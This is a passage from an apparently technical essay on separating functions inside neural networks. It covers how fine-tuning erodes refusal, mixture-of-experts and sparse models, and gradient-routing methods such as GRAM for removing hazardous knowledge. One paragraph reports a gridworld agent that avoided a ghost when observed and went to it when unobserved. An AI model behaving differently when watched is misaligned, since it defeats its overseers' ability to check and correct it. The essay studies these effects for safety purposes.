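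If the task starts out perpendicular to refusal, *Pg* and the first term are zero. The second term remains whenever the task's curvature links it to the sensitive directions. Movement along those directions then grows with *t*², and the damage to refusal grows with the square of that movement, or *t*⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16. The proof assumes that the original model is already optimal at refusing, and it covers only the early part of training. Within those limits, it explains how fine-tuning can damage refusal even when a check at the start shows no conflict.

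### Which kind of separation a partition needs

The two bodies of evidence concern different questions. Experiments that switch off a component show whether it is necessary for refusal, but not whether it serves only refusal or is sufficient for it. In the camera network, deleting the pedestrian head would end pedestrian detection and leave parking unaffected. That would look like perfect localisation, even though pedestrian detection also depends on the shared backbone.

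Refusal seems to have a similar structure. A compact part late in the network determines whether the model complies, but it relies on an understanding of the request that comes from general training. Lee and colleagues found that models without any safety alignment already distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost as well as aligned ones. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for safety. It also fits the evidence that a few safety examples can restore lost refusals, since they have to repair only the final decision.

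Refusal can share weights with other functions and still be protected, provided those functions cannot change the weights. The protected set must also be complete, meaning that it includes every weight and activation through which another function could alter refusal. The localisation experiments show that the sets they identified are necessary for refusal. Completeness is a much stronger claim, and the freezing tests show that the sets found so far are incomplete.

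A partition can accept inputs from outside, as the pedestrian detector accepts the car's speed, if the meaning of those inputs stays fixed. Lee and colleagues' results show how this condition can fail. They trained a probe to recognise harmful requests in the original model and applied it unchanged to versions that had lost their refusals. The probe still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted as a group. With the old threshold, its accuracy was at most 60 per cent in 49 of 72 measurements. A refusal component with permanently frozen weights would have the same problem, because it would still receive the information but no longer interpret it correctly.

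Containment requires exclusivity, because deleting a module has to remove the hazardous capability without harming other functions. The Hindi experiment shows the difficulty on a small scale, since switching off five features that predicted harm also made two of the three models worse at Hindi.

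## Do sparsity and expert routing keep functions apart?

Researchers who tried to freeze refusal had to search for it in networks that use almost every weight for every input. Mixture-of-experts networks use fewer because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and weight-sparse networks use fewer because most of their weights are exactly zero. Neither design assigns functions to specific parts of the network in advance, but either could reduce the number of weights through which parking can disturb pedestrian detection. Both can also make a network easier to study, which may help a developer see that parking affects pedestrian detection but doesn't by itself prevent it.

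### A mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, a set of small MLPs, the experts, takes the place of an MLP block. For a token with activations *x*, the router computes a score *s*ᵢ for each expert, typically the dot product of *x* with a list of weights for that expert. It then turns the scores into shares, as attention does. The layer runs only the *k* experts with the largest shares. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write its output as

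*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *S*ⱼ(*x*),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of expert *E*ᵢ. The first sum covers the chosen experts, and the second covers shared experts *S*ⱼ, which process every token. Their own model has 128 experts in each layer, one of them shared, and activates 8 for each token. It uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time.

To spread the work, developers add a load-balancing term to the loss, a multiple of

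*n* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of routed experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i* and *P*ᵢ is that expert's average share. With two experts and one choice per token, the sum is 1 if the tokens and shares divide evenly. If every token goes to the first expert with a share of 0.73, the sum is 1.46. This term creates a link between functions during training. If parking tokens crowd an expert, the term lowers that expert's share for all tokens, including those that show pedestrians.

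Training one function can also change which expert the router chooses for another. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of two experts, A and B, whose router weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A training step on a parking token, (3, 2), adds 0.2 times that token to B's router weights, which become (0.6, 1.4).

| Token | Scores before | Expert before | Scores after | Expert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
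| Parking (3, 2) | A 3, B 2 | A | A 3, B 4.6 | B |
| Pedestrian (2, 1) | A 2, B 1 | A | A 2, B 2.6 | B |

The step raised expert B's score for the pedestrian token by 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 1.6, so the router now sends the token to B, which may never have processed a pedestrian token. The step used no pedestrian image. It also changed no expert's weights, so freezing the experts would not have prevented the switch. Freezing the router as well would prevent it in this layer, but only if the token still arrived with the same activations, and training can change the earlier layers that produce them.

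All tokens still share the attention blocks, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token), the normalisation, the router and any shared experts. They also share the residual stream's format, so later layers must be able to use each expert's output. A pedestrian token that isn't routed to the parking expert can still receive that expert's output through attention to a neighbouring token that was.

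An expert that the router does not choose for a token adds exactly zero to that token's output in that layer. But this limit applies to one token at a time, and the protected function has to work on every image. A router that does not choose an expert for ordinary pedestrians might still choose it for a pedestrian carrying a parking sign.

### What experts specialise in

Experts in ordinary models seldom resemble partitions, because few serve only one function. Wang and colleagues found that experts tend to specialize in low-level features of text, such as prepositions and punctuation, so a single task uses most or all of them. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to an exam subject lowered scores in that subject by 10 percentage points on average, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by 15.

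*RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert handles a scattered collection of very narrow topics, much like a polysemantic neuron. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the activations, and that we shouldn't expect it to match human categories unless the training objective includes them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) instead describes experts as specialists in fine-grained operations, such as joining word fragments in early layers, recalling subject knowledge in deeper ones, and enforcing formatting near the end. Even if that is right, many functions need the same operations, so an expert that joins word fragments would be used both in refusing a request and in writing a recipe.

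Specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much routing weight each expert received for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts preferred one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. A relative difference of 0.1 was enough to count as a preference, so an expert labelled Hebrew could still be used heavily for English. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) also reports that in vision models, some experts concentrate on particular visual categories while others remain general. According to *MoE Lens* (2026), some language models rely mainly on a small set of experts, which makes two functions more likely to share experts.

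*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the neurons important for a subject are concentrated in a few experts, but that different subjects share some of these neurons. This would explain how routing can be related to subject matter without giving any subject its own experts. During pre-training, importance also shifted between neurons inside the experts while measurements of whole experts stayed stable, so a developer who monitored only the routing would have missed the change.

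A different training method can make experts follow subjects more closely. Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, relies on documents usually having one subject. During training, it averages the share the router gives each expert over all the tokens in a document, selects a pool of experts from those averages, and lets the document's tokens use only that pool. Unlike binding experts to chosen data, this method does not require developers to label the documents.

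With only a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on the exam subjects, and with only an eighth it lost about 3. The complete model did slightly worse than an ordinary mixture-of-experts on four of five sets of tests and slightly better on the other. On school maths problems, for example, it scored 12.0 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for the ordinary model.

These tests show that a small set of experts is nearly sufficient for a subject, but not that the other experts do not affect performance on that subject when the whole model runs, or that deleting the set would remove the knowledge. A developer could run the selected experts as a separate model, so that the discarded ones could not interfere at runtime. But that would bring back the federated design, with one model for each function.

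### Training with mostly zero weights

Weight-sparse training removes connections permanently instead of choosing between sub-networks for each token. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started dense and usually reached their target sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

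They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could do the task while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. At equal task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Deleting a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

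The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A person can check every step, but the circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Any of the other edges that lead into the circuit could let another function disturb it.

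Holding the rest of the network at its average hides such disturbances. A stricter test would let the supposedly irrelevant nodes take any value they had in training and check whether the network still performs the task. This is close to the condition in the seL4 proof, where the other partition may contain anything. Gao and colleagues report that, in early attempts, good results were much harder to get on this test than with average values.

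Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict a failure but did not prevent it. The circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier code comment would mislead the model, and they did. The comment had nothing to do with the list being closed, so this is interference between unrelated parts of the input.

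### How far zero weights limit influence

No signal can cross a connection whose weight is zero. A comment on this line of work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. For direct connections, a zero weight is a stronger guarantee than expert routing because it holds for every input.

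Indirect connections multiply quickly, though. Gao and colleagues usually left each neuron at least four non-zero weights. If every node had four inputs, a signal traced back six steps could come from 4⁶ = 4,096 places, twice the 2,048 channels in most of their models.

Zeroing weights doesn't block every route between functions. Normalisation still links all the channels of the residual stream. At many points, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. A strong parking signal could push a weak pedestrian signal out of the top quarter and erase it, even if no weight connects them.

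Training adds a similar competition between weights, because each matrix may hold only a fixed number of non-zero entries. If an update for parking enlarges some weights, weights used for pedestrians in the same matrix can fall below the cut-off and become zero. A developer could prevent this by fixing the pattern of zeros after training, but updates could still change the remaining weights.

The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think these weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still says it is difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

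*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits active neurons instead of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only 8 can respond to a token. A dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons to match its prediction loss. Another language model described each neuron and used the description to predict when the neuron would respond. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for the dense one, where chance is 50. When the researchers compressed one of the sparse blocks into a dense one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. The sparse design makes neurons easier to understand, but it also makes functions compete for the 8 neurons that can respond to each token.

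### Whether a small circuit is a separate one

Even a small circuit can share parts with other tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts, especially in harder tasks, are often spread over nodes that also perform other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time, had a language model describe the text on which the deletion mattered, and checked the description on new text. The descriptions held up for about 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models therefore still have no short, reliable description of when they matter.

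The circuits may also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), the same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was over 95 per cent accurate, although there is no reason to expect the full model to behave that way. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time when two people in a sentence had the same gender, but many circuits found using only sentences with opposite genders failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, but an engineer would need a reliable search to list what a protected function depends on.

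Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, came closer to testing separation. They trained models of about 416 million parameters, with up to 90 per cent of the weights at zero, to choose the next step in short logical proofs, some needing a single rule and others combining several. In a sparse model, deleting the extra components used only for combined proofs reduced accuracy on those proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs. This is some evidence of one-way protection, though deleting a component is a milder test than letting it malfunction. Whether two models seemed to share many attention heads or few also depended on how the analysis broke ties between equally important heads.

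*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) directly measured the overlap between functions in image networks. Zhang deleted most of the weights in DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes, and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then found a circuit that reproduced the network's decisions about that class equally well in every version.

| Measure | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
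|---|---|---|---|
| How much better the weights cluster than shuffled ones | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, divided by circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The weights looked far more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger and no less shared, so judging separation from the weights alone would have been misleading. Removing 90 per cent of the weights also lowered accuracy by about twenty percentage points. Zhang suggests that deleting weights after training leaves the original organisation in place, whereas training with sparse weights from the start may produce a different one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives this some support. After further training made GPT-2's attention sparse, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads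 for two tasks were the same as before.

### Modules that arise by themselves

Ordinary training might produce separate modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by freezing a trained network and learning which weights a given task needed. One network had learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues warned that this separation might be too weak to prevent interference.

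A second network was trained to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. It learned the same operation twice, in largely separate weights. Removing the weights for one pair left accuracy on the other at 92 per cent or more. Separation therefore depended more on whether the functions shared inputs and outputs than on what they computed. The camera network's functions all start from the same image, so they will probably be harder to separate.

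Image classifiers developed some weights that mattered for only one class. Removing those for "airplane" made the network misclassify airplanes as birds and ships, while other classes lost little accuracy. The remaining weights served several classes, so an update meant for another class could also change how the network classified airplanes.

Another approach is to look for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared pruned networks with shuffled copies of themselves to check whether the grouping was just a side effect of having fewer weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks are often more clustered than random ones. It also added a term to the training loss that rewards clustering, which made simple networks more clustered with little drop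 in accuracy.

Other losses have the same aim. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds on work that gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together end up close to each other. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) rewards a classifier for using similar sets of neurons for images of the same class, different sets for different classes, and few neurons overall.

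Clustering a network's connections has not reliably separated its functions. Zhang cites a 2025 experiment by Golechha and colleagues in which clustering made the circuits for image classes smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised in particular classes. In toy networks with built-in modules, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that the modules specialised only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

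A short calculation shows why a penalty is weaker than a partition. Suppose the loss includes *λ*|*w*| for a connection *w* between two clusters, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Moving *w* slightly away from zero lowers the task loss at a rate of at most |∂*L*/∂*w*| and raises the penalty at a rate of *λ*. Training therefore keeps the connection at zero only if

|∂*L*/∂*w*| ≤ *λ*.

The connections that the sparsity penalty leaves in place are the ones that help most on the training images, so one function has a real effect on another through them. The penalty does not account for what they might do in a rare scene. It also applies only during training, so a later update without the penalty can rebuild the connections it removed. A developer could prevent this by fixing the missing connections at zero, but would first have to decide which weights belong to pedestrian detection.

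## Can training confine a function to a chosen module?

A developer can reserve a module for a function before training and let only data related to that function change the module, instead of searching the trained network for the weights that carry the function. This requires labels, for example to mark which texts are about virology, but nobody has to understand the finished weights. Researchers have developed the idea mainly to contain hazardous knowledge in language models.

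### One expert for each kind of text

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every MLP block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. DEMix uses a document's label to choose one expert for all its tokens, whereas an ordinary mixture-of-experts network learns where to send each token. Training on a medical paper therefore changes only the medical expert and the parts that all sources share, such as the attention blocks and embeddings.

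Gururangan and colleagues then removed experts and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Averaged over the eight sources, perplexity rose from 18.2 with all the experts to 28.5 without the matching expert. A model that had never trained on the source scored 30.6, so removing the expert undid about five-sixths of the improvement from training on that source. The researchers warn that removal does not guarantee forgetting, because the shared attention blocks and embeddings also learned from every source.

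They could also add an expert later while freezing all the other weights. The model then behaves exactly as it did before when it runs without the new expert.

### Choosing which weights learn

DEMix controls which expert runs. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, can leave the whole network running and control only which parts learn. Training normally works backwards from the loss *L*. To find how much the loss depends on a node *v*, it adds up the contributions of all the nodes *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α that depends on the label of the data:

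slope at *v* = Σ α · (slope at *u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, that example sends no learning signal along that connection, but the connection still carries activations forward.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention trees or forests. They added neurons, directed learning from selected words in the forest stories to them, then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this removed more than data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. Filtering was the most durable method when all the forest stories were labelled. DEMix failed unless every forest story was labelled, because its general expert learned about forests from the unlabelled ones.

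In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues directed learning from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss more on general educational text (by 1.94) than on texts about potentially hazardous biology (by 1.69). After a little retraining on general text, and then on two of the biology texts, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above on general text. The module contained biology knowledge, but the rest of the model also depended on it until the retraining.

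Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to behaviour. An agent on a grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could see which one it had reached in only some episodes. Ordinary training on all the episodes produced an agent that avoided the ghost when observed and went to nearby ghosts when not. With gradient routing, separate experts learned the two behaviours. Running only the diamond expert worked better than the ordinary methods, even when the trainers could observe just 1 per cent of the squares.

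### Masking weights instead of activations

Blocking the learning signal at an activation leaves a gap. Suppose a neuron computes *a* = *u* · *x* and passes *y* = *v* · *a* to the next layer. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to *y*, the two weights have the gradients

∂*L*/∂*v* = δ · *a* and ∂*L*/∂*u* = δ · *v* · *x*.

Blocking the signal at *a* stops *u* from changing, but *v* still changes because its gradient never passes through *a*. The block also distorts the gradients of earlier layers, because part of their signal would have come through this neuron.

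*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Selective Gradient Masking. To confine an update to the chosen module, the method computes all the gradients as usual and then sets those outside the module to zero, so the weights outside it don't change. It also sets the module's weights to zero while the model processes text labelled as general, so that the rest of the network learns to work without the module.

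Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They measured the damage from deleting this module by how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The damage was 99 per cent for biology, 38 per cent for the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and 5 per cent for general knowledge. Filtering articles out of the training data instead gave 95 or 96 per cent for biology. For the neighbouring subjects, filtering gave 7 per cent when it removed only biology articles and 67 per cent when it also removed articles on those subjects.

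Strict masking also made the module less useful while it was switched on. The model's biology figure was already 85 per cent before deletion, so it had never learned much biology. A version with a larger module, which also let biology articles change the embeddings and some of the other shared weights, reduced this to 30 per cent. Letting shared weights learn from biology made the model better at biology before deletion, but more biology remained afterwards, when the figure was 88 per cent.

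### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) make that trade-off adjustable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each transformer block one large core MLP and several smaller modules, one for each specialist subject. If *h*_in is the input to this layer, its output is

*h*_out = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*_in).

Here *E*₁ is the core MLP, which always runs, so *m*₁ = 1. The other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and each *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if off. The network has no router, because the label determines the module during training and the developer chooses it afterwards.

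The core weights include the attention blocks, embeddings and normalisation as well as the core MLP. The table shows how each batch of training text affects them.

| Training batch | Parts that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; with probability *p*_cr, also one random module | All the parts that run |
| Text on subject *i* | Core and module *i* | Module *i* always; core with probability *p*_as |

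Each set of weights has its own optimiser. With a single Adam optimiser, leftover momentum could move weights whose current gradient is zero.

The probability *p*_as sets how often specialist text can update the core. At 0, the virology texts change only the virology module. At 1, they change the core every time, as in ordinary training. The probability *p*_cr sets how often the core trains on general text while a module is running, so that the core works whether modules are on or off.

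### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio for each subject. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its loss falls. Another model's ratio is then

number of steps the baseline needed to reach that model's loss ÷ number of steps in the baseline's full training.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology texts as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps, its ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts these texts better than the finished baseline does.

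Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in steps. If the loss is proportional to *s*^−0.1 after *s* steps, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only (1/0.6)^0.1 ≈ 1.05 times the baseline's. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the knowledge has gone.

In a small model trained on children's stories, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and for topics whose modules were on from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for topics whose modules were off from 0.69 to 0.89. Even at *p*_as = 0, when the core never learned from the specialist stories, it predicted them as well as the baseline did after 69 per cent of its training. The core still learns from general stories, which contain the grammar, plot and most of the vocabulary that a story about aliens needs,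 and no rule for routing specialist data can remove that knowledge.

### GRAM compared with the alternatives

The main story experiment used 26 million parameters and two million stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules and the other 44 formed the general data. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several other methods:

- Data filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics, leaving out the stories on unwanted topics.
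- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) first trains a model on general data, freezes it, and then trains a small correction to its weight matrices for each topic. Deleting the correction brings back exactly the general model.
- MaxEnt is an after-the-fact unlearning method. It takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted topics.

The table gives the average compute ratios. The last column shows how well each model predicted the removed topics after brief retraining on them.

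| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. A model that had never seen the removed topics scored 0.78 on them, so the score of 0.77 is about what full removal would produce. Retraining almost entirely reversed MaxEnt's removal, which suggests that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. DEMix did badly throughout because it has no core MLP, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the stories.

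Roland and colleagues gave the models a story opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it still wrote a coherent story, but about tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code) each had its own module and about 40 million tokens. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on those they removed. Their removal also withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas retraining again reversed most of MaxEnt's removal. With its virology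 module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, and LoRA scored about 0.95.

The two methods made slightly different trade-offs in a single comparison at 200 million parameters. GRAM kept more, scoring 0.99 on general text and 1.11 on the subjects it kept, against LoRA's 0.94 and 0.90, but LoRA removed more, scoring 0.61 on the removed subjects against GRAM's 0.69. The training procedure seems to matter more than the shape of the module, since the results barely changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA corrections, or LoRA's corrections as small MLPs.

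### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. Each time, they kept virology and removed the other three specialist subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, using about a fifth of the computation that filtering would need to produce all five combinations. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after retraining. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unusually well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined training batches.

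They suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which carry over to any subject. Large models learn more that is specific to a subject, so removing the subject's texts makes a bigger difference relative to the baseline. But the baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues note in a blog post about the work that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A falling compute ratio therefore doesn't mean the public version of a larger model knows less virology than the public version of a smaller one.

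A GRAM core that matches a filtered model also shares the limits of filtering. If general biology texts contain enough information to work out something hazardous, both models can learn it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a hazardous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

### Missing labels and absorption

A developer is unlikely to find every virology text in a huge training set. To simulate this, Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran the core and all the modules on that text and updated them all. After the specialist modules or corrections were removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the specialist subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below filtering at 0.99.

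Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled texts first creates useful features in the module. These features also help predict related unlabelled texts, so little error remains to drive the rest of the network to learn the same features.

A calculation with two weights shows the effect. Let the output be *u* + *v*, where *u* is in the module and *v* is in the core, and let the correct answer for every virology text be 1. Suppose labelled texts have raised *u* to 0.8 while *v* is still 0. The error on an unlabelled text is then only 0.2. If both weights can learn from that text, their gradients are equal, so *u* rises to 0.9 and *v* to 0.1. Deleting the module then leaves an output of 0.1. If the module had been off for the unlabelled texts, the error would have been 1, and the core would have learned the full answer. This is why filtering and DEMix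 do badly when labels are missing.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much learning leaks out of a module when some of the data meant for it is unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with a module for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, though they tested only sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters.

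Shilov and colleagues also looked at which weights the unlabelled text would change. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the Spanish module than English text did, as absorption predicts. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters, so their measurements support absorption but don't fully explain it.

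Training tends to produce absorption, but this depends on the labelled examples resembling the unlabelled ones. In the GRAM experiment, the hidden labels were spread across all the subjects. A real classifier may instead miss one kind of text every time, such as virology written in an unusual style. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open problem.

Absorption can also put part of a protected function in the wrong module. If the parking module is running while the camera network trains on unlabelled images of pedestrians, the parking module may absorb features that pedestrian detection needs. Pedestrian detection would then suffer if the parking module failed or was switched off.

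### Millions of overlapping modules

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which becomes impractical if a developer may have to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this problem with NULLs, a method developed at the same time as GRAM. Each MLP block has 500 backbone neurons that always run and 8,000 others, called sinks. Each document uses a fixed random selection of 100 sinks.

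NULLs still lets documents change the backbone. An article's sinks tend to learn facts that appear only in that article, because updates from other articles interfere with those facts in the backbone. The sinks receive fewer conflicting updates, so they learn the facts first and leave little error for the backbone to correct. The backbone learns facts that many articles repeat.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. When they switched from one article's sinks to those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article but kept those that other articles shared. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods applied after training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On four general tests, the NULLs model averaged 56.0 per cent and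 an ordinary model 55.5 per cent.

In a second model, the researchers switched off the sinks for the Harry Potter books. The resulting model matched one trained without the books, including in how quickly it relearned them. By contrast, within 10 steps, retraining reversed the effect of a method applied after training.

The articles' sinks overlap, however. Each article uses one-eightieth of the pool, so with 6 million articles, each neuron is shared by about 75,000. Switching to another selection of sinks leaves all the weights in place, but permanently deleting one article's sinks would also remove, on average, 1.25 of the 100 sinks used by any other article. After 80 deletions, (79/80)⁸⁰ of the pool, about 37 per cent, would remain. Ghosal and colleagues also found that slightly more knowledge leaked into the backbone when the pool was smaller and the selections overlapped more.

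### Containment is not protection

If a developer deletes a module and the model then behaves like a filtered one, the test shows that the module contained the knowledge. This is like comparing a shared computer with a federated system, with the filtered model as the reference. But the developer measures the model after removing the faulty part, and a protected function has to keep working while a faulty module is running.

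GRAM's layer formula adds the module's output to the core's. Suppose the camera network uses this design, with pedestrian detection in the core and parking in a module. A later layer reports a pedestrian when one entry of the residual stream is above 1.5. The core contributes 3 to that entry, and on ordinary images the parking module contributes between −0.2 and 0.2. If a bad update makes the module contribute −2, the total is 1 and the network misses the pedestrian. Deleting the module would bring the total back to 3, so the network would pass the containment test.

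The story experiments show that modules can disturb the core even when nothing is wrong with them. With *p*_cr = 0, so that no module ran on general stories during training, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one module on. With *p*_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93, so turning on a module no longer lowered the score on average, but the score with every module off was lower than at *p*_cr = 0. At *p*_cr = 1, the core came to rely on the modules, and its score with all of them off fell to 0.79.

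This robustness also depends on the modules remaining unchanged. General batches update whichever module is running, so some of the improvement may come from modules learning not to interfere with the model's handling of general text. If a developer later retrains the parking module on parking images alone, nothing in that training preserves this property.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing protection, Roland and colleagues switched on all four specialist modules in the 800-million-parameter model, a combination that never occurred in training. The virology score was the same as with the virology module alone. When they instead added the four LoRA corrections together, performance fell in every category. They do not yet know why GRAM did better. In a related test, they gradually increased one module's strength from zero to its normal level, and the score on general text stayed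 at about 1.

These results show that working modules can run together with little average loss. This is useful to anyone who wants to sell different combinations of abilities, since four modules give 16 combinations from one training run. But every module had its trained weights and ran at no more than normal strength, and the scores were averages over ordinary text. An average would hardly change if one module badly disturbed another on one text in 10,000. The researchers did not test protection, which would require giving a module faulty weights, running it beside the protected function and comparing that function's outputs on each input.

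GRAM can offer stronger protection during training. If *p*_as is 0, parking images cannot change the core weights that detect pedestrians, although updates to the core can still disrupt the parking module. Setting *p*_as to 0 also has a drawback, and Roland and colleagues used values of 0.3 and 0.5 in their main experiments. Specialist text therefore updated the core in about a third to a half of its batches.

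### After pretraining

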